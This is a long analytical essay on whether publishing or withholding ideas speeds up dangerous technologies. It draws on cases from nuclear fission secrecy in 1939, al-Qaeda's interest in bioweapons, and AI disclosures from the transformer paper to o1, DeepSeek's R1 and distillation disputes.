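Authors can partly judge whether other people would soon have the same idea from how they came to it themselves. An idea that occurred to them the day after a model release has probably occurred to others too. One that depended on an obscure report from another field may not have. But readers are also more likely to overlook or dismiss an unusual idea, so describing it will often bring development forward by much less than the time someone else would have taken to think of it. For example, 25 years passed before Ellis used the Bell report.

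### What AI research agents change

AI agents that do research could raise $\lambda$ by letting each group try more ideas. If they made every group four times as fast, the wait for an obvious idea with fifty groups would fall from ten weeks to less than three, and the wait for the unusual idea would fall from ten years to two and a half. The most time that a description could save would fall by the same amounts, so the reduction would be larger for the unusual idea. But the wait for an unusual idea may hardly change if users ask the agents only for improvements to existing methods.

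Agents could also raise $n$, but a thousand copies of one model would count as fewer than a thousand independent researchers, because they learned from the same text and are likely to make similar mistakes. At a rate of 0.1 per year each, a thousand independent agents would take less than four days on average to have the idea. If the copies were only as varied as five independent researchers, they would take two years on average.

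Companies that use the same model may reach some ideas at about the same time and all miss others. A description of an idea that the model tends not to generate could be unusually useful, because every company could give it to its agents at once. The advantage might be brief, since developers release new models often and a later one might generate the idea without the description.

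## Can a description matter just by showing that something is possible or worth trying?

A speculative description that leaves out the method could still speed up a technology's development by persuading people to start work on it. In the model of independent discovery, this would raise $n$, the number of groups looking, without making any of them better at the search. Bostrom's idea hazards and attention hazards both work this way. A demonstration with little explanation can have the same effect, as when OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024.

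### Fission, 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted money, because he had patented the idea.

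News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to help keep further work secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing that nobody should publish if splitting uranium released neutrons, since those neutrons might split more atoms. By Weart's account, Szilard was more tentative in the letter, suggesting that "perhaps" physicists should prevent publication and promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi had also written to Joliot-Curie, two days after Szilard did, and hadn't mentioned secrecy.

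In March the French team published evidence that neutrons were released. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly asked the journal to hold back their papers. At the end of the month, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask the French to delay their next results too. Several British and American physicists had already agreed to cooperate or soon would, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from the military.

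The French refused because they believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding to others. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Secrecy also seemed too late, because a news report had wrongly suggested that an American laboratory had already announced their discovery.

On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. This was more encouraging than the true figure, which is about 2.5. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began experiments. In Germany, two groups of scientists independently wrote to government departments at the same time. Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences around this time, though Weart is less sure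 that the French paper was the reason.

Szilard's warning in 1935 persuaded almost nobody, while a measurement in 1939 helped start government research in at least two countries. The measurement wasn't the only cause, since the discovery of fission had already made the idea far more believable. But the two German letters are good evidence that the paper affected when people acted.

Weart says only the Columbia group was running a similar experiment. If the French and Columbia groups had both stayed silent, physicists elsewhere would have had to make the measurement themselves, which might have delayed their programmes by some months. The effect on the first bomb was probably smaller, because the United States built it and American physicists already had their own measurement. Germany started early but never got a reactor working. The French paper could have sped up the bomb through Britain,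 where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 that a bomb was practical, but they might have done so without the paper.

### Results withheld, and a gap in the journals

Open publication continued for about another year, according to the American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945). But a few physicists began to hold papers back. In February 1940 Szilard asked a journal not to print his paper, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would be suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually made the same request.

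In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a result without realising its importance for fission weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Without government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which withheld the sensitive ones.

Weart thinks the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war if Fermi had published it. German scientists concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

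In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue that the Germans were right to give up on graphite. Their recalculation shows that the German graphite was less pure than any that Fermi considered. A German physicist had traced part of the problem to boron in 1941, and the army knew this when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of such materials and needed them to make steel.

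Fermi's withheld figure was also too low, almost certainly because of experimental errors, and happened to match Werner Heisenberg's 1939 prediction in Germany. Publishing it might have encouraged German scientists to look harder for pure graphite, but it wouldn't have given them any. Park and colleagues therefore have the stronger case about Germany. Their argument doesn't cover British and Soviet scientists, who, according to Weart, also neglected carbon and might have gained more from the result.

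The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the Western project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He was well placed to notice because, according to the Nuclear Museum, he had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

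The intelligence reports might have restarted the Soviet programme without Flerov's letter. Open publication had also prompted similar appeals. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, sent in February 1941, urged military use of atomic energy and cited research papers, mostly from abroad. Flerov could notice the silence only because so many papers had come before it, so someone who decides not to write about an idea that nobody has discussed leaves no such gap.

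### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' fears

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by warning again and again how simple they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In 1997 Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attack on Washington would take.

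The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar, and Malaysian police arrested the successor that December. An American commission later concluded that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought, so the tiny budget may make it look less dangerous than it was.

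People who want to cause harm rarely leave a record of where they got the idea. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the nerve gas attack that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out in 1995. In 1998, Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Al-Qaeda may already have wanted a weapon of this sort, and its enemies' warnings may have led it to choose a biological one.

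If so, the warnings led al-Qaeda to try sooner but brought it no closer to a working weapon. These weapons were also much harder to make than al-Zawahiri had gathered from the warnings. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless vaccine strain. A better-equipped group that read the same warnings might have got further.

### AI risk and the founding of AI companies

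People who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) may have helped to start the companies now trying to build it. In February 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had helped DeepMind to get funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had by then been warning about superintelligence for about two decades.

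The claim about DeepMind's funding is plausible. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. But Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the three founders, were already researching intelligence, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The conference probably helped them find money for an idea they already had.

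There is better evidence about OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. In February 2015 Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email he sent Musk three months later. He wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

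OpenAI launched that December. In an April 2016 email, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." When he testified in April 2026, he traced the company to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had called him a "specieist" for ranking human survival above that of AI (Fortune, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

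Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, so he had a reason to emphasise such motives. The emails from 2015 are more reliable because they were written before the dispute. But Altman was asking Musk for help, and might have chosen arguments that would appeal to a rich man who had publicly called AI dangerous. Altman also told Bloomberg that in 2014 he had wanted to start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities (Fortune, 2025). He may therefore have wanted to build AGI before he publicly warned about it.

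Still, Musk and Altman were clearly afraid of what Google might do with AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk was told in a later email, one of the court exhibits collected by The Tech Emails Files, that he was right to fear Hassabis might "create an AGI dictatorship". They would be unlikely to write this way if nobody had persuaded them that AGI was possible and might give one company enormous power. Writing about AI risk probably helped to start OpenAI, though rivalry with Google and the commercial value of AI might have produced a similar company a little later.

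It is less clear how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. OpenAI recruited researchers from Google and other leading laboratories, many of whom would otherwise have continued their AI research there. But competition raised salaries and gave each laboratory a reason to hurry.

Szilard responded similarly to his own fears. After failing to stop publication in 1939, he worked with Albert Einstein to get the American government to support fission research. People who believe that nobody can stop a dangerous technology have a reason to build it first. A warning is therefore most likely to speed up a technology when it convinces readers who could build the technology that it is coming, but doesn't convince them that anyone can prevent it.

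### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was to find out whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had recently started training a model that was unusually good at mathematics, and decided to try it on all the open ones. The effort eventually involved about 10,000 AI agents, which had a proof by 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

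OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had solved a version of a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI therefore started work after hearing an exaggerated claim, and solved a problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not.

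The dispute is about whether OpenAI received more than a rumour. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used a smooth outside force, an approach that Buckmaster says almost nobody else was taking. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that he called it "a bright red flag" when he heard that OpenAI's proof used one too. He had also been putting drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

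OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it became public. It says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, denies a separate allegation that he tried to remove Alpöge's credit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

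OpenAI could have reached the approach without a leak. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force. Its Euler result differed from the pair's in having no outside force. This doesn't rule out that someone passed on a hint, but it makes the similarity less suspicious.

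Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour affected when the company started its attempt. OpenAI would probably have tried such a strong new model on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the proof forward by only a few weeks. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, worries that AI companies can now respond to a mere rumour with so much effort that they overtake the original researchers. He thinks mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions.

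### Why most proposals are ignored

These cases are a biased sample, because historians and journalists write about ideas that somebody acted on, and most proposals get no response. Some AI safety researchers argue that if future AI needs a major new idea, someone has probably suggested it already and been ignored because it looks implausible or hasn't yet worked. If so, the same suggestion from one more unknown person would change almost nothing, even if that person were right. The suggestion would matter more if its author were famous, controlled research funding, explained the idea exceptionally well or released working code.

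A little probability shows why the author matters so much. Suppose a company is deciding whether an idea is worth trying, and somebody claims that it would work. The claim should change the company's odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{it works})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{it doesn't})}$$

Live Science reports that an effort like OpenAI's would have cost a customer $15 million. If success were worth $300 million, the attempt would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 5%. Suppose the company starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Strangers on a forum say an idea will work almost as often when it fails as when it works. If they are 1.2 times as likely to say so when it is true, their claim raises the chance only to 2.4%, and the company does nothing. If a well-informed colleague is ten times as likely to say so when it is true,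 the chance rises to 17% and the company goes ahead.

The claim also stops mattering if the attempt is cheap enough. At a cost of $1 million, any chance of success above 0.3% would justify trying, so the company would go ahead at 2% without hearing the claim. As AI agents make attempts cheaper, a claim that a known idea would work should matter less. A description could still matter if it contained an idea the company had never considered.

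The history partly supports the emphasis on standing. Weart thinks the French might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Al-Qaeda's enemies included a defence secretary speaking on television. But Yudkowsky's arguments reached people with money and influence even though he had neither a degree nor a university post, and a persuasive outsider needs only a few such readers.

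A description's content matters as well as its author's reputation. Joliot-Curie had a Nobel Prize, but his paper also contained a measurement that other physicists could check. Speculative descriptions rarely contain anything like this, which is another reason most of them have no effect.

### Knowing where a rival stands

A company can also learn from a rumour or a demonstration how far its rivals have got. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the effect of such knowledge. In the model, several teams race to build AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the best combination of ability and speed always wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. The danger rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can be certain of winning by taking slightly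 fewer precautions. Its rival is tempted to do the same.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped two of these assumptions. In their model the stronger side doesn't always win, and the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A standard formula illustrates the idea, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two sides' performance and $d$ is decisiveness:

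$$P(\text{side 1 wins}) = \frac{x_1^d}{x_1^d + x_2^d}$$

When $d$ is zero, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. If side 1 performs 10% better, its chance of winning is 52% when $d$ is 1, 72% when $d$ is 10 and 99% when $d$ is 50. When $d$ is low, a small lead isn't worth the risk of an accident.

In this model, competitors who learn each other's capabilities compete harder if they are close and relax if they are far apart. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, races with low decisiveness are safe whatever the competitors know. At moderate decisiveness, the danger is greatest when each side knows only its own capability. Public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer for competitors to reveal their capabilities, partly because a side that wrongly believes it is behind may take unnecessary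 risks.

Weaker competitors take more care when their own mistakes could cause a disaster even if they lose. But each side benefits less from its own precautions, because the other side's carelessness could still do the damage. The second effect is larger, so the overall risk rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

Both models are about capabilities that competitors already have, while a speculative description usually reveals nothing about how far any company has got. But it can change how decisive people believe the race is. Musk, for example, feared that winning would let DeepMind rule the world. In either model, a competitor who believes the race is that decisive has more reason to cut corners when a rival is close. An essay arguing that the first company to build superintelligence will control the future could therefore make a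 race more dangerous, even if it contains no technical ideas.

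## What happened in AI when methods were published or kept secret?

In 2016 most leading AI companies published their research fairly freely. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked whether AI would develop faster if developers released code promptly and published freely about algorithms and ideas. He expected such openness to spread existing techniques only a little faster in the short term, because so much was already public.

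He thought the effect could go either way over a period long enough for new research to reach the market. Companies would waste less effort repeating each other's work. But a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it, and might spend less on research. Companies would still have some reasons to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the company that had the idea a head start, and because talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

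This loss of incentive would come from a general rule, such as a law or a strong custom, that pushed every company to publish. If only one laboratory chooses to be open, the others gain its ideas and can still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom therefore thought one laboratory's openness was more likely to speed up progress than a general rule. He wasn't certain it would, and cited an economic model in which freely given inventions sometimes displace so much commercial research that growth slows.

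AI companies have since published some methods in full and kept others almost entirely secret, so it is possible to compare what happened next:

| First release | What outsiders received | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, June 2017) | Full method and code | First GPT (OpenAI, June 2018) | 12 months |
| Training from human feedback (OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017) | Full method | ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | 5 years 5 months |
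| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Method and a small version | Copy by two students (August 2019) | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Method and results, then limited access | Gopher (DeepMind, finished December 2020) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Method and results, then limited access | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | 23 months |
| o1 preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | Access to the model, little about the method | R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4 months |

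The shortest gap followed the release that explained the least, and the longest followed a method that was openly published. We can't estimate from these gaps how much each disclosure sped up later work without knowing what the later developers were already doing and what they were waiting for.

### The transformer and the first GPT

Google researchers developed the transformer, a design for neural networks, for translation. Older language models processed a passage one word at a time, while a transformer can compare all the words with each other at once. A year after the researchers published the design, OpenAI used it in the first GPT, which learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then needed only a little further training for each new task.

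In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, OpenAI published a language model that used an older design and was trained on Amazon reviews. So OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT without the transformer, but it would have been worse. When its researchers replaced the transformer in GPT with an older design, the average score on their tests fell by 5.6 points.

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, probably mattered more for later models. Older designs have to process words in order, which makes them slow to train, and this becomes a serious handicap as models grow. Without a replacement, much larger models such as GPT-3 might have taken years longer. But researchers had been publishing work on attention, the transformer's main component, since 2014, so another group might have found a similar design fairly soon.

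Google also learned from OpenAI. In October 2018, four months after the first GPT, Google published BERT, another transformer trained on a large body of text before being adapted to particular tasks. Google's researchers made one version the same size as GPT so they could compare the two.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on human feedback in the same month as the transformer paper. In their method, a person looks at two attempts by a model at a task and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the first model trains to earn high scores from the second. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers were interested in this method partly for safety reasons, because people often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do.

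OpenAI began training language models with human feedback in 2019, and in early 2022 it published a detailed account of models that had learned to follow instructions this way. Its rivals already understood the method. Anthropic and DeepMind both published research in 2022 on chatbots trained with human feedback, months before ChatGPT came out, but neither offered its chatbot to the public.

Other companies hurried to release chatbots only after ChatGPT's success showed them how many people wanted one. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu released theirs in March 2023. They could respond quickly because they already had the method, which publication had helped to spread and which they had been able to read about for years.

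### GPT-2 and two students

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It published the method and a small version, then released larger versions in stages until November. Researchers argued about whether this was sensible, and Shevlane and Dafoe later took up the debate.

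In August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model. They used about $50,000 of cloud computing, adapted code that other researchers had published for a similar model, and collected their own training text from the web. OpenAI's plan therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months instead of nine.

Withholding GPT-2 did even less to slow the development of better models. That same month, the chip company Nvidia announced a similar model with about 8 billion parameters and published the code for training it. One of the Brown students later said that a high-school student could copy GPT-2 with this code and enough money. Withholding the trained model delayed other people's use of it, but laboratories needed only the method to build something larger, and OpenAI had published that.

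### GPT-3

The most careful estimate of publication's effect is for GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do many tasks without extra training. OpenAI published a paper on it but kept the code and trained model to itself. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* to find out how other developers had caught up.

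DeepMind had finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, but did not publish it for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022. Meta built it in about 78 days and published it roughly four months later, so it had started about 16 months after GPT-3 came out.

By the time Meta replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B, training such a model cost much less. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or about $49 million and $6 million including experiments and failed attempts. Newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, account for much of the difference. Free software also helped. OpenAI had not released its tools for training such a large model, but Nvidia researchers later published their own, and Meta used them.

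For most developers, the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. A volunteer group called EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips, and by February 2022 had trained a model with 20 billion parameters instead. Google and DeepMind had the chips and the engineers but, according to Rethink Priorities, had not yet appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger.

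This explains why the study ranks publicity first among the things that sped up GPT-3's imitators, ahead of donated computing and free software. Relatively little of the publicity came from the paper, which OpenAI released without its usual blog post. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter, including some of the model writing working software.

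The study estimates that without GPT-3 and an earlier OpenAI paper on how language models improve with size, someone else would have taken another six months to discover either result, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Nobody outside OpenAI announced a comparable model for a full year after GPT-3, so it is unlikely that a rival was about to publish one.

To reach this figure, Cottier first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than researchers would have expected. One method extended the trend in the amount of computing that typical models used, and suggested that GPT-3 was 25 months early. Another allowed for the fact that some models use about ten times as much as the trend, and gave two months. The third was a researcher's guess that GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. The study gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

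$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Cottier then lowered the estimate to six months, partly because interest in large language models was already growing. Some DeepMind researchers had started working on bigger models before GPT-3 appeared, though one of them said GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. Cottier's starting points ranged from two to 25 months, so the final figure is mostly a matter of judgement. It is still the closest thing to a direct estimate of acceleration in modern AI.

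The study also estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have finished about two weeks sooner and EleutherAI about two months sooner. Publishing all of a model's training settings typically saved someone copying it about 8% of the computing cost. Learning that a very large model worked so well therefore saved a strong laboratory months, compared with weeks for technical details. A speculative essay could have predicted that large models would work this well, but it could not have given anyone a model to try.

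### o1, a secret that lasted until release

OpenAI said much less about how it built o1. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, it explained that the model worked through a problem at length before answering and had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI showed that o1 did better with more training and more time to think, and published a few full examples of its reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and otherwise hid the complete reasoning from users.

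Reuters reported in November 2023 on the OpenAI research that led to o1, then known inside the company as Q*, and further reports followed. But the method stayed largely secret, and no rival released anything comparable in the ten months before o1-preview came out.

According to a secondhand account that AI safety researchers have discussed, OpenAI had been holding the advance back for some time. Its employees thought the other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, and the release helped them much more than OpenAI had expected. The account rests on an unnamed source, so it may be wrong about what OpenAI's employees believed. The dates fit the account, since several rivals released reasoning models within months of o1 and none in the ten months before it.

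The same account suggests that the rumours hadn't motivated rivals to copy the results because rivals didn't know how good the results were. Once o1 was public, they could measure its performance themselves. They could also learn something about the method by using the model, and they may have learned more this way than from OpenAI's announcement.

The Navier–Stokes rumour had a bigger effect, but it was about famous problems that OpenAI could try immediately with a model it already had. In 2023, a company that believed the Q* rumours would still have had to work out what to build.

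If the account is right, OpenAI could have kept its lead longer by delaying o1, but it misjudged how much of that lead it would lose by releasing the model because it thought the race was closer than it was. An author who publishes a dangerous idea because "everybody must have thought of this already" could make the same mistake. OpenAI knew far more about its rivals than most such authors do.

### How DeepSeek caught up

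DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the preview of OpenAI's o1. In January 2025 it released the full model, including the weights, with a paper explaining how the model was trained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Ten weeks is very little time to notice a rival's advance, work out how to copy it and train a model, so DeepSeek probably had most of what it needed before o1 appeared. In February 2024 it had published a paper on improving a model's mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning technique it later used for R1. Independent work therefore explains much of its speed, though seeing o1 may still have convinced DeepSeek that the approach was worth pursuing on a much larger scale.

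Another possible route is *distillation*, training one AI model on the outputs of another. It can let people reproduce some of a model's ability without knowing how its developer trained it. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected tens of thousands of o1's worked solutions to mathematics problems and trained an existing open model on them. By 22 November, also ten weeks after o1's preview, their model could solve 13 of the 30 problems in a difficult American mathematics competition.

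The o1 preview solved 12 of these problems, and o1-mini, a smaller relative, solved 21. The distilled model's score differed from the preview's by only one problem, which could easily be chance, so it was roughly as good as the preview on this test and clearly worse than o1-mini. Huang and colleagues also think that many of the groups then claiming to have matched o1 were using distillation without saying so. They warn that a distilled model is limited by what its teacher can do.

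It is disputed whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages in its training data may have included text generated by those models. DeepSeek trained another version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Within days of the R1 paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect on a simple number game for about $30. The method therefore worked without examples from o1, which makes it unlikely that distillation was the main reason for R1's success.

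Researchers can also carry ideas between laboratories when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions researchers who leave better-funded laboratories such as OpenAI for smaller ones such as Mistral, and others who go the opposite way. DeepSeek is known for hiring recent graduates of Chinese universities, so a former OpenAI employee probably didn't bring it the ideas behind R1. Such a transfer seems more plausible between American companies, whose researchers often change jobs within the same city. These transfers rarely leave public evidence, so nobody can say how much they contributed to the reasoning models that followed o1.

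A speculative description gives rivals less than o1 did, because there is no model to test or distil and nobody who has built one to hire. The description could still point a laboratory like DeepSeek towards a technique it already had, but the laboratory would know no more about the results than OpenAI's rivals knew from the reports about Q*. Those reports seem to have had little effect.

### Laboratories with less computing power

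The most advanced laboratories might gain only a few months from seeing a rival's work, while others gain much more. Epoch AI asks whether seeing rivals' work could let a laboratory keep up with competitors that have ten times its computing power. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Small laboratories can copy some advances from limited public information. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Epoch AI suggests a parallel in running, where others tried harder after someone showed that a mile could be run in under four minutes.

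But a published idea also helps the laboratory that is ahead. Large companies read academic papers and study open models, so if an idea makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times the computing power of its rival keeps that advantage. A laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would also need time to train a new model, perhaps three months, while the leader moved further ahead.

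The smaller companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models. This suggests that copying saves them only part of the work, since they would need fewer experiments if they could learn what worked from other people's papers and releases.

Epoch AI thinks distillation helps them more. R1's abilities can be passed on with about 4 billion tokens of its output, which is very little text by the standards of modern training. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition that Huang and colleagues used. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Popular tests can also overstate how good distilled models are at other work. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation can let a laboratory get several times as much out of its computing, though probably not ten times as much.

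If that is right, a company that keeps its method secret but sells access to the model leaves the most useful of these routes open to competitors. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens. Companies can prevent this by limiting their best models to internal use or selected customers, but they lose sales.

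A laboratory that couldn't afford to train GPT-3 in 2020 got no immediate benefit from reading how OpenAI did it. Two years later, training it cost about a seventh as much, partly because of better chips, and the paper was still available. Publishing a method may therefore help weaker groups little at first and more as costs fall, unless someone has given them a finished model in the meantime.

### What companies withhold now

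Google has become much less willing to publish. According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before releasing them. Researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out at all. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

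The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of a Norwegian AI company, who expects such restrictions to slow down other researchers. Her company may benefit from DeepMind's papers, but the patent evidence also suggests that restrictions slow others down. At the rate estimated for patents, a six-month embargo would delay follow-on work by six weeks to four months. The delay would be shorter if rivals could learn the same things by using Google's products.

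Bostrom worried that companies would invest less if they had to share their ideas. Google shared the transformer in 2017, and investors came to worry that it had given up its lead to OpenAI. But AI companies have greatly increased their research spending since then, and Google reacted to the competition by publishing less. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument about a rule requiring openness, because companies were always free to become more secretive. It does support his view that one company's openness can speed up others while they keep their own secrets. He expected openness to have only a small effect in the short term. That looks roughly right for technical details such as training code but too low for a major new method like the transformer, though he was predicting the effect of opening up existing work.

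Anthropic has withheld evidence from publication about how much AI is speeding up its research. In 2026 it gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that METR could assess this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

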